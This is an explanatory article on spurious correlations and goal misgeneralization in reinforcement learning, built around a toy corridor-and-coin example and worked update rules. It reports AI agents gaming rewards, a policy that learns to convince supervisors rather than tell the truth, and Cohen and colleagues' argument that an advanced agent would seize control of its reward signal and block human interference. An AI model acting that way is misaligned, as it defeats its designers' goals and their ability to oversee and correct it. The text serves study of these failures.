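# Spurious correlations in reinforcement learning when the agent has no reference to the intended goal

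## How a reinforcement learner is trained

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act by trial and error. The system takes an action, receives a number that depends on what happened, and adjusts itself so that actions followed by high numbers become more likely. Engineers have used it to train programs that play backgammon and Go, control robots, and steer simulated gliders upward on rising air. It suits problems where nobody can list the correct action for every situation but somebody can write a rule for scoring results.

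A reinforcement learner is trained on a score, which can differ from the intended goal, meaning what the designer wants the system to bring about during and after training. The system receives the score but need not represent the goal. If some feature of the training environment always accompanies a high score, the system can learn to act on that feature and score perfectly throughout training, even though the designer cared about something else. In this setting, a spurious correlation is a relationship between a feature or action and the score that holds in training but does not track the intended goal once conditions change.

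### A corridor with a coin in it

In a toy example, a simulated robot moves along a corridor one square wide and ten squares long, with a wall at the right end and a locked gate at the left. A coin always lies on the tenth square, against the wall. The robot starts on a random square to the left of the coin and can step left or right. It receives a reward of 1 for touching the coin, which ends the attempt, and 0 for every other step. The designer wants the robot to collect coins wherever they lie.

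The corridor is a simplified version of the video game CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

### Agent, environment and reward

The agent is the program that chooses the robot's moves, and the environment is everything the agent interacts with. By convention, anything the agent cannot change at will is part of the environment. This includes the robot's own wheels and camera, as well as the calculation of the reward, even when that calculation runs on the same computer as the agent.

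At each step, the agent receives an observation and selects an action, here a move to the left or the right. The environment then enters a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. The state is everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next. The observation is the information that reaches the agent. The field's standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process, assumes that the agent observes the state directly, while a common variant gives it only an observation (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024, *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*).

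An agent that received only the number of its own square could never learn to seek coins, because its input would not change when the coin moved. The corridor robot's camera shows the whole scene at every step, including the coin, but the difficulty still arises.

An episode is one run from a starting square to the end of the attempt. The learning method tries to increase the return, which is the total reward still to come in the episode. Most methods discount later rewards:

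G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is a discount rate between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a coin the robot touches on its next move adds 1 to the return, while one it touches on its sixth move adds 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so a shorter route to the coin gives a higher return.

### What the agent learns

Training changes the agent's policy, the mapping from what it observes to what it does. The policy alone determines the agent's behaviour. It often consists of probabilities, such as "step right with probability 0.99 on every square".

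Many agents also learn a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from a state or an action. Under a policy of always stepping right, the fourth square has a value of about 0.59 and the fifth about 0.66. Stepping from the fourth to the fifth earns a reward of 0 but takes the agent to a square with a higher value, so the value function can guide the agent through the long stretch where every reward is zero. Because a value predicts reward, it estimates how far the intended goal will be met only to the extent that reward reflects that goal.

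A model-free learner chooses by stored values or habits. On the fourth square, it compares the high value stored for "right" with the lower one stored for "left". A model-based learner uses a model of the environment, which it may have learned from experience, to work out consequences before it acts. It predicts that moving right leads to the fifth square, then to the sixth, and eventually to a reward of 1. The boundary between the two is not sharp, and many systems combine both methods. Abel and colleagues argue that researchers struggle to define even this distinction precisely because the field has a standard mathematical model of environments but none of agents, although some exact definitions exist.

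Another common design, the actor–critic, trains two components. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a value function. When an action turns out better than the critic estimated, the learning rule makes the actor more likely to repeat it. Once training stops, the actor can run without the critic. Langosco and colleagues used this design for the agents they trained on CoinRun.

### Training and deployment

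The training distribution is the set of situations the learner meets in training and how often it meets each one. Deployment is the agent's use after training, when the situations may differ. Varying the training situations does not by itself remove this difference. The designer of the corridor could vary its length, floor colour and starting square over a million episodes, and the coin would still lie against the right-hand wall in every one.

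Designers commonly stop the learning before deployment, so the policy no longer changes. Abel and colleagues count this among the field's unexamined habits. They say researchers tend to treat learning as a search for a solution, after which the agent can stop, and give less attention to agents that keep adapting. If somebody moved the coin, an agent that was still learning would reach the wall, receive no reward, and have some evidence that its policy had gone wrong. A frozen policy would not change in response to that evidence, and there may be no reward in deployment at all, since nobody needs to keep computing it.

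### From the intended goal to the policy

A designer turns a goal into a reward function, the function determines the rewards the agent receives, and those rewards shape what the trained agent does. Information is lost at each step.

The intended goal covers cases that the designer has not yet thought about, such as a corridor with two coins or a coin glued to the floor. It also includes the designer's reasons, which help settle such cases. If the designer wants coins because they are worth money, the robot should leave a plastic one where it is.

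The designer writes the reward function, the rule that produces the reward, but has to leave out the reasons behind it. Some goals may also be impossible to express as a reward function. Researchers commonly assume the reward hypothesis, which is that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. In 2023 Bowling and colleagues worked out when this holds, and Abel and colleagues summarise the result. A goal here is a set of preferences over outcomes, and a reward function captures it if ranking agents by expected return gives the same order as ranking them by those preferences. Such a reward function exists exactly when the preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms of expected utility and a fifth axiom about outcomes shifted in time.

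Some goals fail these conditions. The axiom of completeness requires a definite ranking (ties allowed) for every pair of outcomes, and Abel and colleagues doubt that people always have one. Someone may think that happiness and justice, or a walk on the beach and a breakfast, cannot be measured on a single scale. Abel and colleagues cite the philosopher Ruth Chang's remark that a stick cannot be greater than a billiard ball outright, only greater in some respect such as mass or length. To write the reward function, a designer with such values must still decide how much of one is worth how much of another, and the finished function does not show that the designer found them incomparable. Another axiom, independence, requires that mixing the same third prospect into two gambles not change the preference between them. The economist Maurice Allais showed that people's choices often violate this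 axiom, so it excludes certain attitudes to risk. Abel and colleagues ask designers to know what the axioms exclude and to stay open to other ways of stating a goal, including constraints and logical formulas.

Designers also make the mistake of writing a reward function that gives high reward to behaviour they do not want, which is called reward misspecification. For example, a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture pieces and lose the game.

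The corridor has neither problem. The designer ranks "coin collected" above "coin not collected", and the rule gives a reward of 1 for touching the coin wherever it is. Langosco and colleagues call the training reward function the "intended objective", using one term for both the designer's wish and the rule written for it. This does little harm for CoinRun and the corridor because the rule is right, so any failure must arise after the rule is written.

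The reward function is defined for every arrangement of robot, coin and wall, but the agent receives its output only for the situations it visits. It never receives an output for a coin in the middle of the corridor. A robot that starts on the fourth square and walks right receives 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1. Nothing in this sequence shows what earned the final 1. At that moment the robot has touched the coin, reached the wall and completed a run of steps to the right, and a rule that rewarded any one of these would have produced the same six numbers.

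The last loss occurs when the learning rule turns rewards into a policy. Each reward shifts the policy's parameters a little and need not be stored afterwards, so the trained policy is a set of dispositions to act, without a record of the experiences that produced them. In training, a policy that steps right on every square and a policy that finds the coin in the camera image and steps towards it both earn the highest possible return. Which one the agent learns therefore depends on other influences, such as the structure of the network, its starting parameters and the details of the learning rule.

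### Evaluative and instructive feedback

Feedback on an action can be evaluative or instructive. Evaluative feedback measures how good the learner's action was, but doesn't show whether another action would have been better. Instructive feedback specifies the correct action, whatever the learner did. Supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that include the right answer, uses instructive feedback. Reinforcement learning uses evaluative feedback, so the learner has to explore, because it can find out that an action was second-best only by trying the alternatives.

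A teacher giving instructive feedback would supply the label "right" on the fourth square of the corridor. The reinforcement learner steps right and receives a reward of 0, the same reward it would have received for stepping left. Only the reward of 1, several moves later, distinguishes the better step from the worse, so the learning rule has to use that reward to evaluate the earlier moves.

Neither instructive nor evaluative feedback includes a statement of what an action is for. A teacher who labelled every square "right" would give the learner the correct action each time, but the learner still couldn't tell whether the point was the coin, the wall or the direction. Evaluative feedback provides even less information because it also leaves out the correct action.

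A reference to the intended goal would be something in the learner, such as an input, a variable or a stored target, that represents what the designer wants and that the learner checks outcomes against. A basic reinforcement learner starts without one. It has only its observations, its actions and its rewards. The reward function checks the outcome, but it is part of the environment, and the learner receives only the resulting number. The learner can compare this number with the reward it predicted, but it has no "coin collected" condition to compare with the robot's final position.

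The claim that the agent has no reference to the intended goal is only about what the designer supplies. Training might still produce an internal representation of the coin that guides what the agent does. Rewards are also evidence about the intended goal, and they can be strong evidence in a sufficiently varied environment. When textbooks describe reinforcement learners as having explicit goals, they mean maximising reward, which is distinct from the intended goal even where the two coincide.

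Some learners receive a goal as an input. A robot arm may get the coordinates where it should put an object, and a language model may get a written instruction. The learner can then check outcomes against the goal, provided that training leads it to use the input that way.

### Coin, wall or right

After training, the robot steps right from every square and touches the coin in every episode. It may have learned to get the coin, to reach the wall, or to go right. All three would produce the same moves in the training corridor, so watching the robot there for longer can't show which one it learned.

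Changing the corridor can show whether the agent has learned to get the coin, reach the wall or move right. If the coin is on the second square and the robot starts on the fifth, an agent that has learned to get the coin goes left, while an agent that has learned either of the other two goes right. Removing the coin and swapping the wall and the gate separates those two, because an agent that has learned to reach the wall now goes left. In the first test, a coin halfway between the robot and the right-hand wall would not distinguish these agents, because a robot heading for the wall would touch the coin on the way.

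Tests like these provide evidence about the agent's learned goal, the outcome that best describes what its behaviour aims at outside training. Langosco and colleagues use the term "behavioral objective" for much the same thing. In CoinRun, they also had to ask whether their agent was moving right or heading for a tall wall. Unlike the other two answers, "go right" is a direction rather than an outcome, so an agent that fits it may have nothing that should be called a goal.

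## When a correlation with reward is spurious

A reinforcement learner's actions cause its rewards, so the statistical definition of a spurious correlation does not work for it. In statistics, people usually call a correlation spurious when neither thing causes the other. Children with bigger feet read better, for example, because older children have bigger feet and more practice at reading. But when the corridor robot steps right from the ninth square in training, that step causes it to receive a reward of 1. If it steps left from the same square, it receives 0.

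The correlation between going right and reward is spurious only relative to the intended goal. The reward function gives 1 for touching the coin, and going right leads to the coin only because the coin is at the right end. The correlation is spurious because going right would no longer achieve the intended goal if a designer moved the coin, even though the goal and the reward function would stay the same.

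Whether a correlation is spurious depends on what the designer intended. Suppose a second designer wants the robot to park beside the right-hand wall and uses the coin only to mark the spot. Every observation and reward in training would be the same, but the robot should now learn to seek the wall rather than the coin. Langosco and colleagues met this problem with an agent they trained to reach a yellow line in a maze. The agent later preferred a yellow gem to a red line. They count this as a failure only if the designer meant it to collect lines.

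Whether a correlation is spurious also depends on the conditions the agent will meet. If every corridor in the world has its coin against the right-hand wall, going right always does what the designer wanted. A learner could come to rely on going right even if the correlation were imperfect. If the designer had put the coin elsewhere in one training episode out of a hundred, going right would still have preceded reward in nearly all the others.

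### How spurious correlations arise

Some spurious correlations arise by chance. Suppose a learner sees ten episodes, about half of which end in reward, and the camera image contains 1,000 irrelevant yes-or-no details, such as whether a certain floor tile has a scratch. If each detail is independently a yes or a no with equal probability in every episode, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching success and failure in all ten, so on average about one of the 1,000 will match perfectly. After twenty episodes, the average falls to about 0.001. More training of the same kind removes these coincidences, but not spurious correlations that have other causes.

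A hidden common cause can produce both the feature and the reward. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, tested an agent whose task was to visit coloured spheres in the right order. Each episode used a new random order that the agent could not see, but in training an expert bot visited the spheres in that order. The order determined both the bot's path and the location of the next reward, so following the bot correlated with reward even though the bot's movements did not cause it. When Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still followed it and kept collecting negative rewards.

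No rule of the task requires the coin to be at the right-hand wall of the corridor. The designer put it there in every training level, so further episodes only repeat the pattern.

Something that usually helps achieve the goal also correlates with reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze where it needed a key for each chest and received reward only for opening chests. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent still tended to gather all the keys before it opened the remaining chests. A key does contribute to the goal, unlike the wall in the corridor, but only while a chest is left to open.

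The misleading feature can also lie in the feedback process. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot hand that learned from human evaluators watching through a camera. The hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle. In most ordinary attempts, appearing to grasp the object correlates with actually grasping it, but the agent found a position that produced the appearance without the grasp.

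### Misaligned goals that correlate with reward

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) ask which goals a policy would learn if it were much more capable than those that existed at the time. As a working rule, they hold that policies are more likely to learn goals that correlate more consistently with reward, all else being equal. They call a goal misaligned to the extent that it conflicts with widespread human preferences about how AI should behave, such as honesty. They give three reasons why a misaligned goal might correlate with reward.

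Consistent reward misspecification can teach a policy an unintended goal. If human supervisors assign rewards based on false beliefs across many tasks, the policy may learn the goal of convincing people, because that earns more reward than telling the truth.

A policy can also fixate on feedback mechanisms, meaning that it learns a goal about the machinery that delivers reward, such as "maximise the number that the supervisor records". This can happen even when the reward function is right, because controlling the machinery directly yields high reward under any reward function.

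The remaining reason Ngo and colleagues give is spurious correlation between rewards and features of the environment. They expect training on a wider range of tasks to remove many of these correlations but not all. For instance, many real tasks require resources, so training on a wide range of them could keep reinforcing a goal of acquiring resources.

Ngo and colleagues reserve the word "spurious" for features of the environment, but a definition relative to the intended goal also covers goals about the feedback machinery. A rise in the recorded number accompanies reward in training, but the number can also rise when the designer's goal has not been met. In consistent misspecification, by contrast, the unwanted behaviour keeps earning reward in new conditions, so the fault lies in the reward itself. Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap. The robot hand fits more than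 one because the evaluators gave high rewards for a failed grasp, misled by how it looked on camera.

Ngo and colleagues' working rule can't rank the coin and the wall, because both correlate perfectly with reward in the corridor. For such ties, they point to inductive bias, a learner's tendency to prefer some explanations of the same data over others. They expect training to favour simple goals, which need not be desirable.

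### Goal misgeneralization and similar failures

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent trained with correct rewards is put in new conditions and competently pursues something other than the intended goal. It differs from reward misspecification, whose standard example is the boat-racing video game CoastRunners.

Most people take the aim of CoastRunners to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but does not directly reward progress round the course. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei explain that they and their colleagues trained an agent on this score because they assumed it would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to their reappearance. Although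 its boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, the agent scored 20 per cent more on average than human players.

The CoastRunners agent earned a high reward for the unwanted behaviour, which makes it a case of misspecification. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, illustrates misspecification with King Midas, who got his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold. In goal misgeneralization, the reward function would give the unwanted behaviour a low reward if it were still computed. The corridor robot that walks past a relocated coin to the wall would receive 0, and the agent of Shah and colleagues did receive negative rewards while it followed the anti-expert. Running the reward function on the unwanted behaviour is therefore a practical check. A high reward points to misspecification, and a low one points to a failure in what the agent learned.

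Krakovna and colleagues attribute the CoastRunners result to badly designed reward shaping. A shaping reward is an extra reward for progress toward a goal, which makes the goal easier to learn. It can change which policy is best unless it has a "potential-based" form, in which the designer assigns a number Φ to every state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a move from state s to state s′. With no discounting (γ = 1), these additions cancel around any closed loop, so an agent gains no extra reward by going in circles. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe a 1998 experiment without this safeguard, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for steering a bicycle closer to a destination. The agent learned to circle the destination at varying distances and never arrived.

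In both the bicycle and the maze with keys, the agent pursued a means instead of the end. Randløv and Alstrøm put the means into the reward function, which is misspecification. Langosco and colleagues rewarded only the end, but their agent still learned to pursue the means. Marklund and colleagues argue that reward functions often mix people's real ends with their beliefs about how to achieve them, so mistakes like the one with the bicycle are probably not rare.

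The boundary between misspecification and misgeneralization depends partly on how people use the terms. Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the "task specification", so by their definition a designer who always puts the coin at the right-hand end has specified the task badly. The check above also works only if the reward function assigns a reward in the new case. When people score behaviour by hand, they may not have decided how to score an unfamiliar case. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained with human feedback, gave competent answers to questions that its developers did not intend it to answer, such as how to commit crimes. Shah and colleagues conjecture that this was goal misgeneralization, and Ngo and colleagues describe the example as speculative.

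Overfitting is good performance on the training examples but poor performance on fresh examples of the same kind. A robot that always started from the fourth square might memorise "six steps right" and fail when started from the second. Langosco and colleagues note that agents tend to memorise such sequences when their training lacks variety, and they consider training varied enough to produce robust skills a precondition of goal misgeneralization. A robot that seeks the wall would pass a test on new corridors from the same generator, so the usual check for overfitting would not reveal its mistake. The terms sometimes overlap, as "observational overfitting" is another name for learning spurious correlations between rewards and features of the environment.

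Ngo and colleagues, among others, use the term capability misgeneralization when an agent simply becomes incompetent in new conditions. When Shah and colleagues turned the agent's view of the spheres upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. They use the term goal misgeneralization only if the model has the capabilities needed for the intended goal in the new setting, but its behaviour fits some other goal. They provisionally define a model as capable of a task if it could learn to do the task well with little further tuning, compared with training from scratch. Langosco and colleagues do not require this capability. Neither group requires the agent to represent a goal internally.

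A more competent agent can do worse. In the sphere task, an agent that does nothing or moves at random usually ends with a total reward of 0 or 1, while the agent that skilfully followed the anti-expert ended well below zero.

### The underdetermination argument

A reward function can be right for every possible transition and still not determine what the agent learns. A transition consists of a state, an action and the state that follows.

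1. The learning rule uses the reward function only through the rewards that the agent receives.
2. Two reward functions that agree on every transition the agent samples in training therefore produce identical updates.
3. Training may never sample a transition on which the two functions differ.
4. In that case, the choice between the two functions makes no difference to what the agent learns, and something else decides.

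In the corridor, let R be the function that gives 1 for touching the coin, and R′ be the one that gives 1 for reaching the square beside the wall.

| Step | R (coin) | R′ (wall) | Occurs in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onto an empty square away from the wall | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Onto the tenth square, with the coin there | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Onto the second square, with the coin there | 1 | 0 | No |
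| Onto the tenth square, with the coin elsewhere | 0 | 1 | No |

REINFORCE, one of the simplest learning rules, shows why the updates match. After an episode, it changes the policy's parameters θ for each action a that the agent took in a state s:

Δθ = α · G · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here α is a small step size, G is the return that followed the action, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of change that makes the action more likely in that state. Only G depends on reward. A robot that starts on the eighth square and steps right twice receives rewards of 0 and then 1. With γ = 0.9, G is 0.9 for the first step and 1 for the second, whether the designer wrote R or R′.

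If two training runs, one with R and one with R′, start with the same parameters and use the same sequence of random numbers, the two robots have the same policy and make the same moves in the first episode. They receive the same rewards, so the learning rule makes the same update, and their policies are still identical when the second episode begins. The same reasoning applies to every later episode, so the designer who wanted coins and the designer who wanted the robot at the wall end up with identical robots. If each designer then puts the coin on the second square and the robot on the fifth, their robots will behave the same way, which cannot satisfy both designers.

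The rewards still rule out policies that step left or stand still, but they do not determine which of the remaining policies the agent learns. Shah and colleagues attribute that outcome to random effects and to the model's inductive biases, which include how easily a network learns one feature rather than another.

The argument holds even when the rewards contain no error or noise. According to *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), some texts equate the reward signal with the reward function, while others treat the signal as limited and perhaps distorted information about a true reward function. In the corridor, the information is limited, but it is not distorted, because every reward matches R exactly.

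### Planning, variety and pretraining

In some planners, the reward function affects behaviour through more than the rewards the agent receives. Suppose the designer installs the code for R in a planner that can predict where each move leads. If the coin is on the second square, the planner can run the code on the predicted outcome of going left and get 1, even though training never included such a case. Replacing R with R′ would now change the robot's behaviour.

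Many planners have only a learned substitute for the reward function. The essay *Reward Function Design* says that actor–critic systems generally rely on the learned value function to tell good complex plans from bad ones. Ngo and colleagues describe a planner called PlaNet, which uses one learned model to predict the results of its actions and another to predict their rewards. A reward model trained in the corridor has the same ambiguity as a policy trained there, because the coin and the wall predict the same rewards. Ngo and colleagues add that if the reward model is biased, improving the environment model can make the outcome worse, because the system plans more competently for the wrong goal.

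Whether training separates the two functions depends on what the agent tries and what its environment contains. The corridor robot can try every action on every square, but it cannot move the coin, so exploration alone won't separate them. The designer can move it, and one episode with the coin on the second square and the robot to its right is enough to produce different rewards under R and R′. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure in CoinRun by placing the coin at random in only 2 per cent of the training levels.

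Each change of this kind separates only some of the hypotheses. Moving the coin around distinguishes it from the wall but not from a plastic imitation, and a designer who has never thought of plastic coins will not include any. Shah and colleagues also found that a few cases that separate the hypotheses may not be enough. In their Monster Gridworld, an agent received a reward of 1 for each apple and −1 when a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which earned no reward but destroyed any monster that ran into the agent. Good play means collecting shields while monsters remain and apples once the monsters are gone.

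One agent trained on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present, and was then tested on 200-step episodes. In the longer episodes it often destroyed all the monsters, but it kept picking up shields afterwards and collected fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. Its training rewards did distinguish collecting apples from collecting shields, because it was rewarded for apples and never for shields. The rewards it lost by overvaluing shields were evidently too small or too rare to correct it. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200-step episodes. Rewards that fit two goals equally well are therefore enough to make the intended goal ambiguous, but an agent can also learn the wrong goal when its rewards distinguish the two.

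An agent can also use information other than reward to tell two correlated goals apart. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports tests on levels with randomly placed coins and no additional reward information. One agent, ACE-Prudent, learned to distinguish getting the coin from going right and tried to do both. Another, ACE, showed a person images of the two possible reward functions and received one bit of feedback about which was correct. It needed this feedback because the unlabelled levels could reveal the two hypotheses but not which one was intended.

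Pretraining also affects how a language model extends what it learns from reward, because the model has already learned from a large body of text before reinforcement learning begins. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions in English, and it also followed instructions in French. The rewards for English instructions were consistent with both "follow instructions" and "follow instructions in English", yet the model generalised in the more useful way. Ngo and colleagues suggest that a goal with fewer restrictions may be simpler for a network to represent.

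This is evidence that inductive bias can favour the intended goal, and it is consistent with the argument that factors other than reward determine the result. It doesn't show that inductive bias will favour the intended goal in general. Ngo and colleagues argue that a sufficiently capable model could understand what its developers wanted without adopting that as its goal, because the training algorithm selects for good performance in training and for whatever its inductive biases favour.

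### Partial identifiability

The underdetermination argument has a counterpart in the mathematics of reward learning, in which a program tries to infer a reward function from data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines how much a program could learn from unlimited data. A reward function is partially identifiable when even unlimited data would only narrow it down to a set of candidates.

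A source of data can be treated as a function f that takes a reward function and returns the data that reward function would generate. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of data from that source can distinguish R₁ from R₂. The source therefore sorts all reward functions into groups, and a learner can at best find the right group. This ambiguity is harmless when every reward function in the group leads to the same result in use. For example, a program that needs only the best policy for one environment can use any reward function under which that policy is still best.

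One theorem by Skalse and colleagues covers a learner that sees whole episodes with their exact returns, which is close to what an ordinary reinforcement learner sees. Even with infinite data, such a learner can identify the reward function only up to two kinds of change. The first is potential-based shaping in which Φ is zero at every starting state. The second, which they call a mask, is any change to the reward on unreachable transitions, those that no episode can include.

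The shaping has no effect in the corridor, which leaves only the mask. The robot can start on any of the first nine squares and the episode ends on the tenth, so Φ is zero on every state it can reach. If the position of the coin is part of the state, every step with the coin elsewhere is unreachable, and R and R′ differ only on those steps. Even exact returns for every possible training episode would therefore not distinguish R from R′.

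Asking people which of two complete episodes is better still leaves the reward undetermined for transitions that never occur in training. If people can instead compare any possible fragments of behaviour, including fragments that begin in states where no training episode starts, unlimited comparisons determine the reward for every possible transition. For example, a robot could step onto a coin on the second square even though this never happens in training, so a person can be asked to judge it. The theorem assumes a particular pattern of human error, in which people make more mistakes when the two fragments are closer in value.

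Small differences between training and deployment can also matter. Suppose a slippery floor makes "step right" succeed 80 per cent of the time and leave the robot in place otherwise. A reward function that gives 0 for either outcome averages 0 for this action. So does one that gives 1 for success and −4 for a slip, since 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−4) = 0. On a floor where half the steps slip, the first function still averages 0, but the second averages −1.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that this gap can be arbitrarily large wherever the two environments behave differently. The result applies to any learner that gets only average rewards from its data, including every learner that works from action values or from policies computed from them. It requires reward functions that can assign different values to different outcomes of the same action. A learner that saw the separate rewards for successes and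 slips would be able to distinguish the two functions.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that if an agent can reach very different situations in deployment than in training, the learned reward function will depend mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias. Their results suggest that data from several environments would reduce the ambiguity about the reward function. The theorems apply to small, fully observable environments with finitely many states, and they assume infinite data generated by the process the learner expects. With finite data and inconsistent human judgements, a learner could usually infer less about the reward function than the theorems allow.

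### The achievement and the signal

Reward is a way of communicating a goal. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter propose informing an agent of a goal it does not know in advance through a channel that carries one signal for how good the agent's situation is. The agent's task is to maximise that signal. Hutter later contributed to an argument about how this can go wrong.

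Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that reward data do not distinguish "the goal was achieved" from "the reward signal was issued". In their example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the state of the world is, and a camera passes this number to the agent as its reward. The agent can model its reward as either the number on the box or the number in front of the camera. Both models predict every reward correctly while the camera points at the box.

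The agent could test whether its reward depends on the number on the box or the number the camera sees by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. It would receive a reward of 1, which contradicts the box model unless the box also reads 1. No such test can contradict the camera model, because every reward comes through the camera. An agent that planned to maximise reward would then have a reason to take control of the camera and to stop people from interfering.

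The ambiguity between the coin and the recorded reward is harder to remove than the one between the coin and the wall. More varied training can rule out the wall as the goal. But even if the designer scatters the coins, changes their colour and adds plastic imitations, the computer will still record a 1 every time the robot succeeds, so varied training cannot rule out the record as the goal.

Cohen and colleagues present their conclusion as following from a few assumptions, six of which Cohen assesses in a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. The agent must form hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human does, and act rationally on what it stands to gain or lose by learning more. It must not have a large inductive bias against hypotheses about the physical signal. An experiment that separates the hypotheses must sacrifice little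 reward under either hypothesis. The last two assumptions are that an agent with enough available actions can probably do whatever theory does not rule out, and that a sufficiently advanced agent will beat a weaker opponent in any game it is possible to win.

Cohen accepts that inductive bias would protect some agents. An agent that has only ever seen chessboards has a simple model in which reward comes from winning at chess. The rival model has to include the Earth, a computer on it and a memory cell that records the result, so the agent would probably favour the simpler one, as would the corridor robot. Cohen expects most advanced agents to lack this protection because they will do useful work in the real world and will already have models of it that include computers. Using figures he calls optimistic, he gives a 10 per cent chance that the assumption about bias fails for at least three-quarters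 of extremely advanced agents. This estimate is his own judgement, and no experiment supports it.

Critics also object that a successful agent need not be trying to obtain reward at all. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. A learning rule such as REINFORCE strengthens whatever produced the rewarded action, whether or not that included any thought of reward. A later note limits Turner's essay to model-free methods like REINFORCE.

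Cohen's reply concerns agents that have to work out a new task as they go. If an agent gets fifty attempts at each of a series of unfamiliar video games, it can do well only by testing ideas about where the score comes from and acting on the best one. Cohen argues that the agent would find this strategy useful elsewhere too. The reply is persuasive for agents that must learn from reward while they act, but much less so for a policy that has practised one task and can succeed by repeating what worked.

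An agent that is given its reward function as code might still tamper with its reward, even though it seems to have no need to guess what is rewarded. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning (2019)* raises the possibility that such an agent would interfere with the code. Cohen doubts that a model-based agent would do this, since it has no need to model a function it already has. He thinks it would interfere with the function's inputs instead. In the real world an agent sees only part of the state, so the function has to work from observations, and the agent could arrange to receive observations that score well. To prevent this, a designer would have to write a function that correctly interprets every possible history of actions and observations, which Cohen considers beyond anyone's ability.

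The argument also requires that the agent can still run the test. Cohen acknowledges that the original paper should have stated this as a separate assumption. An agent that knows it no longer receives rewards can't learn anything by holding up a sheet of paper, because no reward will arrive to show which hypothesis is right. If it still gives some weight to both hypotheses, the rational course is to maximise a weighted average of the two. In the example of the magic box, Cohen expects such an agent to put a 1 in front of the camera and guard it, while also working to raise the number on the box.

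## How learning credits the wrong feature

When the rewards in training fit both the coin and the wall, the learning rule determines which one is credited. It strengthens whatever the agent saw or did before the reward. Most reinforcement learning methods use policy-gradient updates, prediction-error updates or both, and neither kind contains a term for the cause of the reward.

### Credit in a policy-gradient update

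For each action in an episode, REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient rule, changes the policy's parameters by:

Δθ = α · G · ∇ log π(a | s)

The return G combines reward that the action caused with reward that would have come anyway. The gradient points in the direction that makes the action more likely. It depends on what the agent observed and did, but not on the reward.

Suppose the robot starts on the eighth square of the corridor, steps left by mistake, and then steps right three times to the coin. With γ = 0.9, the returns for its four steps are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. All four are positive, so the rule makes all four steps more likely, including the step left, which only delayed reaching the coin. Later episodes correct this, because stepping right from the eighth square brings a return of 0.9 and so a stronger push.

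Learning credits features in the same indiscriminate way. Suppose the policy uses only two facts from the camera image, the directions of the coin and the wall, each coded as +1 for right and −1 for left. The policy multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results to get a total z, and steps right with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For a step to the right, the gradient for each weight is (1 − p) times the number it multiplies.

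Both weights start at 0, so p starts at 0.5. With a step size α of 0.1 and a return of 1, a rewarded step to the right adds 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05 to the coin's weight and the same amount to the wall's weight, because the wall was also on the right. The two features have the same value at every step in training, so their weights always receive the same update.

### Credit in a prediction-error update

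A value function learns from the difference between what it predicted and what happened. In temporal-difference learning, the standard method, the prediction error after a step from state s to state s′ is:

δ = R + γV(s′) − V(s)

R is the reward for the step, V(s) is the value the agent predicted for the old state, and γV(s′) is the discounted value of the new one. A positive δ means the step turned out better than predicted. When the episode ends, there is no further reward to predict, so δ is R − V(s).

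This rule passes credit backwards. Suppose the agent stores a separate value for each square. The ninth square has gained a value of 0.4 because the coin lies next to it, and the eighth still has a value of 0. The next time the robot steps from the eighth square to the ninth, it receives no reward, but the error is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The eighth square gains value because it came before the ninth.

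If the value function is instead a weighted sum of visible features, the rule changes the weight w of each feature i by:

Δwᵢ = αᵢ · δ · xᵢ

The number xᵢ is 1 if feature i is visible and 0 otherwise, so only visible features gain or lose credit. Each visible feature's credit changes by the same error δ multiplied by that feature's learning rate αᵢ.

### A calculation with coin and wall

This example covers only the last step of each episode, when the coin and the wall are both in view and the reward is 1. Both weights start at 0, and the learning rates are 0.1 for the coin and 0.3 for the wall. The higher rate stands for anything that makes the wall easier to learn, such as filling more of the camera image.

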